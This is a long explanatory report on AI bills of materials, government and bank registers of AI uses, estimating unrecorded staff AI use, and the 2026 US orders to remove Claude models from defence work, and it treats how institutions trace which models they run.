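An invented supplier, Northgate, sells a customer-service product built on another invented company's hosted model. A shortened record might look like this:

```
LIST            author: Northgate; updated: 2 June 2026
SYSTEM          Northgate Replies 3.2; use: customer service
                components: hosted model, help-page index, refund tool
                data flow: customer > Northgate > Example AI > Northgate
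MODEL           name: Example Large; producer: Example AI
                identifier: example-large-latest; version: unknown
                hash: unknown; parent model: unknown
DATASETS        training data: unknown
INFRASTRUCTURE  Northgate's cloud servers; Example AI's hardware: unknown
SECURITY        filter for malicious instructions; access by API key
PERFORMANCE     uptime: 99.9%
```

A customer that searched its suppliers' lists for Example Large would find this product. But if Example AI announced that only its March version was faulty, the customer couldn't tell whether the product was affected, because the identifier ends in "latest". Northgate could solve this by requesting a specific version and recording its identifier. It can do much less about the other unknowns, which only Example AI could fill in.

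Software can search thousands of such records only if suppliers lay them out in the same way. The two main formats for software lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now record models, datasets, licences and a model's ancestry. In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model", according to *Minimum Elements*, a draft plan for a program that checks AI lists. Its training details go into an attached *model card* (a standard description of a model), and each dataset is a separate component. SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields for AI models and datasets, according to *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026). If nobody has established a model's licence, the record can contain the value "NoAssertion", which is equivalent to "unknown".

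Northgate could therefore put most of its record into either format. But fields such as security controls have no agreed vocabulary, so two suppliers using the same format could describe the same filter so differently that a program wouldn't recognise the match.

### Completeness on Hugging Face

The largest measurement of AI bills of materials covers open-weight models. In July 2026, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* reported on the records that a free program from OWASP, a software-security organisation, produced for models on Hugging Face. The researchers started with all 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They didn't fill in gaps by hand, because they wanted to know what a program could extract from the published information.

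The program also scores each record out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories, and a model's points in each category are the share of fields present multiplied by the category's weight. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average shares.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
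| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| External links | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

These points add up to about 57. The program then deducts 10% if a record lacks two or three critical fields, 20% if it lacks four or more, and a further 5% if it lacks at least five "important" ones. After these deductions, scores averaged 54.3 and ranged from 46.6 to 68.7, so no model came close to a complete record.

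The average slightly overstates how complete the records are. The required fields give the format, serial number and version of the list itself, and the program always fills them in, so every model gets 20 points regardless of its documentation. The other four categories average about 37 points out of 80 before deductions.

The individual fields varied much more than the scores:

| Field | Share of records that contain it |
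|---|---|
| Model's name, version and package identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Link to source code | 59% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training | 0% |

Nearly every record had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than a placeholder. A buyer who checked only that the field was filled would have passed almost every record.

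The zeros probably result as much from the program as from the models. It is hard to believe that no publisher of the 97,940 models had described what a model was for. More likely, the program often failed to recognise the description. The researchers acknowledge that the program's extraction method may have affected which fields appeared.

A score of 54 is also less worrying for incident response than for oversight. A hospital trying to find a downloaded model would search by name, identifier and version, which every record contained. Someone deciding whether the model was suitable for patients would need its limitations and safety assessment, which were usually missing. But the study counted which fields were present without checking whether they were correct. It also doesn't report how often records named a model's parent, information the hospital would need to find derivatives.

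The study can't show whether popular models have better records, because it used downloads only to choose the sample. The 269 models that reached the highest score came mostly from well-known families, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and many were compressed or redistributed copies. This is weak evidence that popularity helps, since those families have so many copies that we would expect many of them at any score.

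Models with both a research paper and a declared dataset had fuller records than models with neither. Of the models with both, 99.6% linked to source code and 49% gave technical limitations, compared with 55% and 7% of those with neither. Publishers who document one thing probably tend to document others, so a buyer could treat a missing dataset as a warning that the rest of the record may be incomplete.

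### Tools that make the lists

The OWASP program can use only what a model's publisher has posted on Hugging Face. AIGen, a tool that Pepe and colleagues built, collects information while a company develops its own model. It takes settings and test results from MLflow, a program that many developers use to track training, and adds details from the sites where they store code, data and models. If one source fails, it tries the next. For fields that need prose, such as the model's limitations, a language model reads the code and documentation and writes an answer.

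Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects, including one that analyses chest X-rays and one that predicts air quality. It filled in 124 fields, of which the researchers rated 59% perfect and 32% good. The remaining 9%, or about 11 fields, had substantial gaps or errors. Fields copied directly from MLflow and similar sources were consistently perfect. The language model sometimes invented details, and it often couldn't describe a model's limitations because nobody had written them down.

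The test conditions were easier than those at most companies. The researchers added MLflow to all eight projects themselves, so AIGen always had tidy records to read. They left a trial in a company's own systems for later. They also rated the fields that AIGen filled in, not whether it had found every model and dataset. All eight projects trained their own models, so we can't tell from the results how AIGen would handle a product like Northgate's.

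*TAIBOM* addresses a different weakness, which is that anyone can type a false entry into a list. It proposes that developers digitally sign the records of their training data, code and finished model, and link them using hashes. If someone later swapped the model's file, the new file's hash would not match the signed record. A developer who discovered a faulty training program could also use the links to trace which models it had produced.

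*TAIBOM* compares its approach with model cards, CycloneDX and SPDX by working through four situations, such as tampering with a model or poisoning its training data, but it does not measure how well the approach performs in use. It also leaves open how to withdraw signatures after somebody finds that a signed component is compromised, which an incident team would need to do. Signing very large datasets is another unsolved problem. The paper suggests signing samples of the data, but tampering outside the samples could then go unnoticed.

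Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, tried recording a program's components while it was running, which can catch models it loads late. They tested this on a cancer-prediction program in a simulated research environment. The method would be useful for models on a hospital's own servers, but not for those hosted by an outside provider.

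### Who should move first

Suppliers have little reason to fill in a voluntary bill of materials that no customer wants, and customers can't easily demand one until somebody has settled what it should contain. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, addressed this problem in a June 2026 memo co-written by Allan Friedman, who had led the US government's work on software bills of materials.

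In the supply-led approach, developers, customers and security experts would first agree on a short list of fields. The Institute doubts that the G7 list can be that list. It argues that a list can't be a minimum if nobody has to meet it, and that fields such as security controls are too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently. It also objects that the agencies didn't involve enough of the people who would have to use the list. The Institute would start with nine fields for each model and nine for each dataset, in addition to an ordinary SBOM. One of the model fields would be the model's ancestry, which would otherwise be included in a description.

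In the demand-led approach, customers would start now by requiring suppliers to know what is in their products. The Institute has drafted a contract clause that requires a supplier to keep an inventory of its software, models, datasets, tools and services that is good enough to assess new risks promptly. The supplier could keep this inventory private but would have to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires a similar inventory of software components, without prescribing its format.

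Each approach could fail alone. Without customers who want the result, talks about fields could go on for years. If customers write their own requirements first, suppliers may have to prepare a different list for each customer. Private inventories also leave customers dependent on suppliers' assurances, and every new threat would start another round of letters like those of Y2K. The Institute therefore wants both approaches to proceed together. Its draft law would give officials 540 days to settle the fields and another 180 days to require the list in government contracts, almost two years in all.

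US government demand has weakened. Morgan Lewis reports that in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the rule that made agencies collect security assurances from software suppliers, and left each agency to judge its own risks.

Many suppliers will object that the lists reveal trade secrets. The Institute accepts that the largest AI developers treat their training data and their models' ancestry as secret, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. It proposes openly recording each gap as a "known unknown" and hopes customers will then press for more. The US Commerce Department conceded more when it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. It had proposed that companies file component lists every year, but after complaints about sensitive information it let them keep their evidence and produce it on request.

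Recording the gaps is reasonable for training data, which a hospital rarely needs in an emergency. It works less well for a model's ancestry. If someone finds a dangerous fault in a popular open-weight model, the hospital has to treat every product marked "parent unknown" as possibly affected, and if most suppliers write that, the lists will hardly narrow the search. A supplier may also prefer not to reveal which hosted model it uses, perhaps because the model is cheap. That secret seems much less worth protecting, since the customer has to know which model it is to respond to a warning about it.

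The second objection is cost. The Institute agrees that vague requirements could make companies spend money on information of little use. It expects a short common list to bring cheaper, automated tools, but doesn't estimate the cost. In the 2024 trial at the software company, public sources filled 40% of the fields for outside models, so someone would still have had to find the other 60% or mark them as unknown. This is a good argument for the Institute's shorter list, but a weaker one against asking for a model's name and version, which a supplier must already know to call the model.

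The third objection is that customers won't use the lists, and the experience with Log4j supports it. The Institute concedes that the lists alone don't improve customers' security much, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group likewise wants them connected to vulnerability scanners. The Institute replies that a list can be useful even if no customer searches it. Suppliers learn what they depend on by making the list, and they may be in breach of contract if a customer later finds a component it omits. The Institute also wants a working group to develop ways of using the lists while others decide which fields the lists should contain.

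That reply gives suppliers a reason to be accurate, but a hospital that has to find a faulty model by evening still needs searchable, current lists. Morgan Lewis suggests that buyers consider contracts for riskier uses that require suppliers to update their lists promptly whenever a model, dataset or other component changes. A small hospital might do better with a simpler clause that requires each supplier to name its models, use fixed versions and give notice before changing them.

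### Where the product runs and what it does

Suppose every supplier delivers a complete list, and a hospital learns from one that Northgate Replies 3.2 contains a faulty model. The list doesn't show which departments have installed version 3.2, because Northgate makes one list for each version and gives it to every customer.

The list has a field for the intended area of use, but Northgate fills it in before it knows how customers will use the product. The car park office might use it to answer questions about permits, and the pharmacy to answer questions about medicines. Both would receive a list with "customer service" in that field. The pharmacy might also have connected the product to patients' records, and Northgate's list would not include that connection.

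Agents make this harder because some last only as long as a single task. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges that a list of components can't show what such a system is doing at a particular moment.

The hospital has to match Northgate's list with its own record of installations, owners, permissions and uses before it can decide to switch off the pharmacy's copy first.

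## Audits of AI registers and surveys of unapproved use

In December 2020, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. Agencies update their inventories every year and send them to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which combines them. Auditors have checked several of these inventories, so their faults are better documented than those of most private registers.

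### How the federal inventory grew

The US federal government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 agencies (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). About half of them, 1,818, were in full use or in a pilot (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). Three years earlier, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted about 1,200 uses at 20 agencies, of which only about 200 were running (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

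Government Executive puts this growth at 105% over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024. It is hard to say how much of the growth was new AI. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, but a spokeswoman said that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had started to report research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. On Brookings' figures, NASA's 407 extra entries make up more than a quarter of the year's growth.

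The rules also changed what counted as AI. Agencies had to list every regression model (a common statistical technique), however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. A higher total can therefore mean more AI, better coverage or a broader definition, and the inventory alone doesn't show which.

Some of the growth was almost certainly real. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that at 11 agencies, uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while total AI uses only about doubled, from 571 to 1,110. A change in reporting rules is unlikely to explain a roughly ninefold rise in one kind of AI.

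The public inventory leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's review of the Defense Department's AI safeguards, cites defense officials as saying the department had reported 378 uses as of February 2026. NASA is far smaller but reported more, so the two probably count uses differently.

### Incomplete entries and missing ones

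In its 2023 audit, GAO found that five of the 20 agencies had given full information about every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some entries didn't show whether a project was planned or already running, and two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI. GAO told all 15 to correct their lists. The Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its next inventory as proof of its corrections, but GAO found that gaps remained.

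The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory has since improved. GAO found in February 2026 that the latest version contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But the entries still gave little detail about how well the department's immigration enforcement tools performed, so an inventory can meet every requirement without giving readers enough information to judge the systems it lists.

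Across the government, entries for the riskiest systems still have large gaps. Agencies must mark a use as "high-impact" if AI is the principal basis for certain important decisions, and must then describe their tests, monitoring and appeal process. Brookings found that more than 85% of entries for high-impact uses in full operation lacked some of this information.

The high-impact label also creates work, which gives agencies a reason to avoid it. By April 2026, they had to apply minimum safeguards to their high-impact uses or stop them. FedScoop reports that several agencies revised their inventories around that time, and some removed the label from particular uses. Agencies had decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they were of a type that OMB presumes to be. This resembles what happened when Air Force units stopped calling their systems mission-critical once the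 term brought deadlines, but the evidence is weaker here because the government had narrowed the definition since 2024. Brookings matched 207 uses that agencies had marked as risky in 2024, and 175 of them kept a high-impact label in 2025.

Brookings could do this only for the thousand or so uses, about half of the 2024 list, that appeared under the same agency and name in both years. Agencies are supposed to give each use a permanent identifier, but some don't, so a reader can't tell whether an unfamiliar entry is a new system or an old one with a new name.

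The Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses in March 2026, more than five years after the original order. Its officials could not explain the delay because they had few records and the staff responsible had changed, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on AI in small-business contracting. FedScoop reports that the agency did have an internal list of 21 uses from 2024, which it showed to GAO.

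Six months after that first inventory came out, the agency's inspector general found that it left out a system the agency was piloting to detect fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed and recommended that the agency set up a process for collecting information about AI uses from all its offices.

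### The tax agency's list

The most detailed audit, published in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Unlike most audits, it includes enough dates to estimate how much an early inventory missed.

The IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022. GAO later found 43 others that the agency had started before that month but did not add to its inventory until 2023 or later. If all of them belonged on the first list, the IRS had recorded 10 of at least 53 projects, or at most 19%. This figure is rough because some of the 43 were probably still in development and the rules at the time may have exempted others. Still, it suggests that an institution's first register may contain only a small part of its AI projects.

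The inventory reached 126 active uses by June 2025, and some were added very late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to identify employees who might misuse its data, and added the system to the inventory 31 months later.

GAO also found uses that were still missing from the inventory. The IRS pays a company, ID.me, to check taxpayers' identities, but IRS officials didn't know the company used AI to do it. The criminal investigation unit had several contractor-supplied AI tools that gather information online to build cases. Officials there thought the government's 2024 rules were unclear about commercial tools, and worried that listing theirs would reveal too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a more detailed list for the unit, so an incident team would at least know whom to call.

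Some IRS officials knew that the agency had an AI inventory but did not realise that it covered software from contractors. A search of the agency's contracts might have found such cases, but as of May 2025, procurement staff had not done a full search, and thousands of documents remained unexamined. Staff pointed out that a contract usually describes the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. A simple keyword search could therefore miss relevant contracts, but the IRS already owned contract-management software, listed in its own AI inventory, that could search the full text with AI.

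The entries themselves were uneven. GAO found at least one fault in 62 of them:

- More than 25% of uses had no statement of the expected benefit.
- Almost 10% lacked the project's status or its stage of development.
- At least 10% did not name every business unit involved.

The missing units matter most for incident response, because somebody has to tell those units to stop using a faulty model. A missing benefit matters mainly to the people who decide whether to keep paying for the system.

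Two entries also combined uses that GAO thought the IRS should list separately. One covered a tool that selects tax returns for audit, which researchers had developed and two other business units had adopted. The other covered both a program that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about code. IRS officials replied that each entry described a single scenario, which their definition allowed. Combined entries may be adequate for an annual report, but separate entries are better in an emergency, when the agency might have to stop the chatbot and keep the translator, or warn one unit before the others.

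The IRS used to review each entry for quality but suspended the reviews in early 2025 after losing staff. It then accepted entries that had only a name, some contacts and a business unit, reasoning that a partial entry was better than none. This seems sensible for a short-staffed office, because it gives up detail to improve coverage, and a security team that has a contact can ask for the rest. The gaps in documentation have continued. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the IRS kept inconsistent records of data-quality checks on its high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

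The inventory could also have saved the IRS money. Staff in the small-business unit built an AI tool to analyse a tax form and later learned that another unit had a similar tool for the same form. They told GAO that they might have avoided some of the work if they had known about the other tool. Savings like this may give people a reason to keep a register current between emergencies. The Air Force had no such reason to update its Y2K inventory once the deadline had passed.

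### Searching the inventory for a model

Even a perfect federal inventory would be a poor tool for finding a faulty model, because it has no field for the model's name or version. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 23 fields for an ordinary use and nine more for a high-impact use in full operation. They cover the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the supplier, the system's name, the data and the safeguards.

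A reader can still search the register's entries for a product. Government Executive found Microsoft's Copilot in 102 uses and Anthropic's Claude in 25. These figures are a starting point for tracing models, but they are not counts of deployments. An entry that names only Copilot doesn't show which company's model answered the request, and an entry for a supplier's product may not mention the model inside it.

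Agencies may also report 20 common kinds of commercial AI collectively. These include some of the main uses of language models, such as drafting documents, writing code, summarising reports and searching an agency's own information. An agency with the same tool in many offices can report it once. The Department of Energy publishes a separate table of these categories with an estimated number of licences for each, according to its inventory page. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reported. A single line in the inventory could therefore represent use by thousands of people in hundreds of offices.

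OMB introduced collective reporting because it considered separate entries for every commercial product not feasible. For oversight, it is probably right, since Congress does not need to know about each office that uses AI to sort its email. But the products that agencies report in least detail are also the most widespread, so an incident team would have the most trouble tracing them.

The inventory's timing also causes problems. Agencies had to submit their 2025 lists in December and publish them by late January, and the combined edition appeared in April. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists more often but generally requires only the annual one. If the lists had included model versions, many would soon have been out of date, since Anthropic retired eight of ten Claude versions in a year. Once an agency retires a use, it has to list it in just one more edition before deleting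 it. Anyone who later needed to know whom a faulty model had affected might have to look for old copies of the list.

### Britain's transparency records

The British government publishes a longer record for each tool under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The standard dates from the beginning of 2022, according to the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Ministers announced in February 2024 that departments would have to use it.

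Hardly any public bodies published algorithmic transparency records in the first two years. The UK government had published 59 records by May 2025, but 53 of those had appeared in the previous 12 months, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The other six date from the period when publication was mostly voluntary.

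In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, questioned Sarah Munby, the senior official in the science and technology department. She conceded that "there's more to do on transparency", according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*. In its March report, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the committee complained of slow progress and of "only a relative handful of records" by January, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government faces uphill struggle with AI* (2025).

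The government then promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record for every tool within the standard's scope that departments had identified by March. It did so, and the total has reached 125 records, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the website of the OECD, an international economic organisation.

Nobody can tell from the 125 records what share of the government's tools the public can now see. The promise excluded the public bodies attached to departments and covered only tools that departments had already identified, so a department that overlooked half of its tools could still have kept it. To estimate that share, an auditor would have to look for tools independently, in contracts or on computer networks, and count how many had no record.

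The British template is more useful than the American one for tracing a model. The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024) explains that the government separated information about models from information about datasets that year, partly because several departments might use the same commercial model for different purposes. If departments described their models precisely, a search for one model could find several tools that use it. But the records are written for the public, and a department does not need to revise one each time a supplier changes versions.

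### Banks and the European database

Bank supervisors have asked for much more than this, and for longer. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two American bank supervisors, told banks to keep an inventory of their models and put a specific party in charge of it. The inventory was to cover models in use, in development and recently retired. For each model, banks were to record its purpose, actual use and restrictions, its inputs and components, the people responsible for it, and when it was last updated. They were also to record the dates of past and planned validation, in which people who did not build the model check whether it works.

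Components can include other models. If one model estimates how likely borrowers are to default and a second uses that estimate to set interest rates, the inventory should link them. A bank that finds a fault in the first model can then trace its effects to the second. The Army could not do this with its Y2K interfaces.

The guidance also applied to models from suppliers. A bank was expected to ask the supplier how it had built and tested the model, monitor the results itself, and plan for the supplier withdrawing the model or ending support. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has applied similar principles to banks that it allows to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

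Banks are therefore the best example of an institution with the authority and the motive to keep a list of models. Their supervisors can examine it, and a model that misprices loans costs the bank money. But these rules set out what a bank should record, and can't show that any bank has recorded everything. The American guidance was also written for models that turn data into numerical estimates. A language model that drafts letters to customers produces no such estimate, so a bank could have an excellent inventory of its credit models that omits the language model.

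The European Union's AI Act will create a mostly public database of high-risk AI systems. Companies will have to register products for purposes such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, and public authorities that use such products will have to register too. A company's entry will give the company's name, the product's trade name and intended purpose, whether it is still on the market, and the countries where it is available. Systems for policing, migration and border control will go into a section that the public can't see, and those for critical infrastructure will go into national registers. AI in medical devices falls under other parts of the Act and doesn't need an entry. The duty to register was due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed it to December 2027.

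| Register | What an entry describes | Whether it identifies the model |
|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | One agency's use of AI | Only if the agency mentions it |
| British transparency records | One tool | It has a separate part for information on models |
| Bank model inventory | One model and its uses | Yes, but it may omit chatbots |
| EU database | One high-risk product | It gives the product's name, but not necessarily the model inside |

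Of these, the bank's format is the best for a hospital searching for a faulty language model. The hospital would have to extend it to chatbots and to models inside other products, and add each model's exact version and how to stop each deployment.

### Unapproved use by staff

All four registers depend on somebody reporting a use, so they easily miss shadow AI. An institution can look for it by asking staff or by examining records of its network traffic. These two methods often give different results, even if both work properly.

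Suppose 400 of a hospital's 1,000 employees say in a survey that they used AI for work last month, but the network logs show visits to AI services from only 250 employees' computers. Some of the 400 may have used a phone or worked at home. Others may have used an AI feature inside ordinary office software, which the logs would record as normal traffic to the software company. The logs can also overstate work use, because some of the 250 may have used AI for personal tasks such as planning a holiday.

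The wording of the survey matters as much as the method. People who use the hospital's approved assistant would answer yes to "Have you used AI at work?" Asking "Have you used an unapproved AI tool?" would miss people who don't know which tools the hospital has approved, and some who do know but fear getting into trouble. It would be better to ask which tools people used, for which task and through which account, and let the security team work out which uses were approved.

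Staff are more likely to answer honestly if the survey is anonymous, but then the hospital can't match an answer to a computer in the logs. The hospital could ask for the team, the tool and the task, but not the person's name. This would protect people reasonably well in a large department, but not in a team of three.

Published figures on unapproved use need the same scrutiny. A company that sells monitoring software may gain customers if the problem looks large. The logs it analyses come from its existing customers, which may have had more unapproved use than other organisations or may have already blocked much of it. The percentage of staff who use unapproved tools is also a poor guide to how many deployments an inventory lacks. An inventory might need only one entry for thirty nurses who use the same chatbot to summarise the same form, but it would need three for a programmer with three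 unrecorded agents.

### Estimating what the lists miss

A hospital can use the disagreement between two methods to estimate how many deployments neither has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. If few do, the lake must contain many fish they haven't caught.

Imagine that a staff survey finds 80 deployments and the network logs find 70, with 50 on both lists. Together they have found 80 + 70 − 50 = 100. The logs found 50 of the survey's 80 deployments, or 62.5%. If the logs also found 62.5% of all the deployments in the hospital, the total is 70 divided by 0.625, or 112. The same calculation in one step is:

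```
estimated total = survey × logs / both = 80 × 70 / 50 = 112
```

The hospital has therefore missed about 12 deployments, and its combined list covers 100 out of 112, or 89%. The survey alone would have covered 71%. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 102 to 122 through chance alone.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a deployment more likely to be on the other, but it usually does. A well-known project with its own budget will appear in both the survey and the logs, while an employee who hides a chatbot from the survey may also keep it off the hospital's network. The two lists then overlap heavily on the obvious deployments, and the hospital concludes that it has found nearly everything.

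Suppose the hospital has 200 deployments, 100 open and 100 concealed. The survey and the logs each find 80% of the open ones and 20% of the concealed ones.

| | Survey finds | Logs find | On both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Concealed | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| All together | 100 | 100 | 68 | 147 | 200 |

A single calculation for the whole hospital gives 147, more than a quarter below the true total. Separate calculations for the open and concealed deployments give the right answer. A real hospital can't sort its deployments so neatly, but it could make separate estimates for purchased software, staff accounts and programs written in-house. Each estimate would rest on fewer deployments, so chance would affect it more. Only four concealed deployments are on both lists, so one more would lower the estimate for concealed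 deployments from 100 to 80, and one fewer would raise it to 133.

Such calculations cannot account for deployments that neither method could find. If the hospital in the first example also had 38 chatbot accounts on personal phones that staff would never admit to, the estimate would still be 112, but the true total would be 150 and the coverage 67%.

Missed matches can also make the estimate too high. If a tool is listed in the survey as "the letter assistant" and in the logs only by a web address, the hospital may not notice that both entries refer to the same deployment. If it finds 40 matches instead of 50, the estimate rises from 112 to 140. The hospital therefore has to agree on what counts as one deployment and check doubtful matches by hand before it calculates the estimate.

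The best second list misses deployments for different reasons than the first. IRS officials did not report ID.me because they didn't know it used AI, so another survey of the same officials would probably have missed it too. Asking each supplier directly might have found it. Suppliers don't know about the free tools that staff download, but network logs may show them. A hospital that compared all three sources would get a better estimate and a list of specific deployments to add to its inventory.

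## The 2026 orders to remove or switch off Claude models

In 2026 the US government twice forced Claude models out of use. The Defense Department (also called the Department of War) spent about seven months removing them from its own systems and from contractors' work on defence contracts. In June, Anthropic disabled two of its newest models for every customer within hours of an export-control order. The department and its contractors had to find out where Claude was running, but Anthropic didn't need to know this to disable its models.

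Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. One was Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helps the military analyse intelligence and plan strikes. Other contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used it to help make them.

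Anthropic could not have given the department a list of these uses because it could not directly see what the department did with its models. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic's own records would have identified the partners' platforms, but perhaps nothing beyond them.

The name "Claude" could also hide differences between models. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. An inventory could have helped identify the cause only if it distinguished the two.

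The department and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Claude. The department wanted it for "all lawful purposes" and did not want a supplier to have a veto over its decisions. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) explains. It thought that such surveillance violated fundamental rights and that AI was too unreliable for such weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that one of the designations was arbitrary and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic's restrictions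 would compromise military operations, and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Orders passed down the hierarchy

President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase out what was already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The deadline then moved twice. The table traces the memos that Breaking Defense describes in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

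| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announce the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, allows 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies issues a nearly identical memo, which restarts the 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | 29 September |
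| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells contractors to report all use by 1 August | 1 September |

The Air Force took 49 days to turn Davies's April memo into its own order, which was less than a page long. The laboratory sent its notice 49 days after that, when 98 of the 180 days had passed. It set its deadline four weeks before the 180 days ended, to leave time for paperwork and contract changes. Some contractors had heard from the laboratory before July. Any that had not were left with 23 days to report their uses of Claude and 54 days to remove them.

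The laboratory expected to receive its contractors' reports 155 days after Hegseth's announcement. Contractors may have spent most of that time waiting for instructions, so the figure is a poor measure of how long it takes to locate a model. A better inventory would have shortened the search but not any wait for instructions.

The laboratory did at least ask for contractors' findings a month before they had to remove Claude, much as the Kaspersky directive had put reporting before removal. If one contractor reported that a product contained Claude, the laboratory could warn thirty others that used the same product but had reported nothing. But it would need their software lists as well as their answers about Claude, because a contractor that had found nothing would have had no reason to mention the product.

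### What contractors had to find

Contractors reported their own use on an online form. Davies's March memo also required them to certify full compliance by the deadline (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). A contractor could do both honestly and still be wrong, because software companies often build on each other's products. According to Breaking Defense, the person using an application may see no obvious sign that it relies on Claude.

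Suppose an engineering firm buys a program that summarises test reports using another company's search service, which calls Claude. To find out whether the program depends on Claude, the firm can ask the program's maker, which may have to ask the search service. A firm with 200 software suppliers would have to start 200 such inquiries, and each could lead to several more.

Microsoft began turning on Anthropic's models in Copilot by default seven weeks before the ban, so a firm that used Copilot might have gained access to Claude without changing suppliers. A contractor that had checked its office software in late December would have needed to check it again.

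Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that it was "really hard for most vendors to certify" that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. One of his examples was open-source code that Anthropic had written. This code doesn't necessarily contain a model or send anything to one, so a contractor that searched only for Claude models would miss it.

Contractors also had to work out what the ban covered. Hegseth at first barred them from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the department later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the department's formal notice as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of a military contract, according to The Journal's *Pentagon says it is labeling AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The regulations behind one of the designations refer to anything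 a contractor uses in performing the contract, which sounds broader than Amodei's reading.

The differences would have mattered a great deal to the invented engineering firm:

| How the firm uses Claude | Hegseth's announcement | Later limit to defence contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a product it sells to the Air Force | Covered | Covered |
| To write code for that product | Covered | New work probably covered; finished code unclear |
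| Inside accounting software it uses for all its clients | Covered | Unclear |
| To write advertisements for civilian products | Covered | Not covered |

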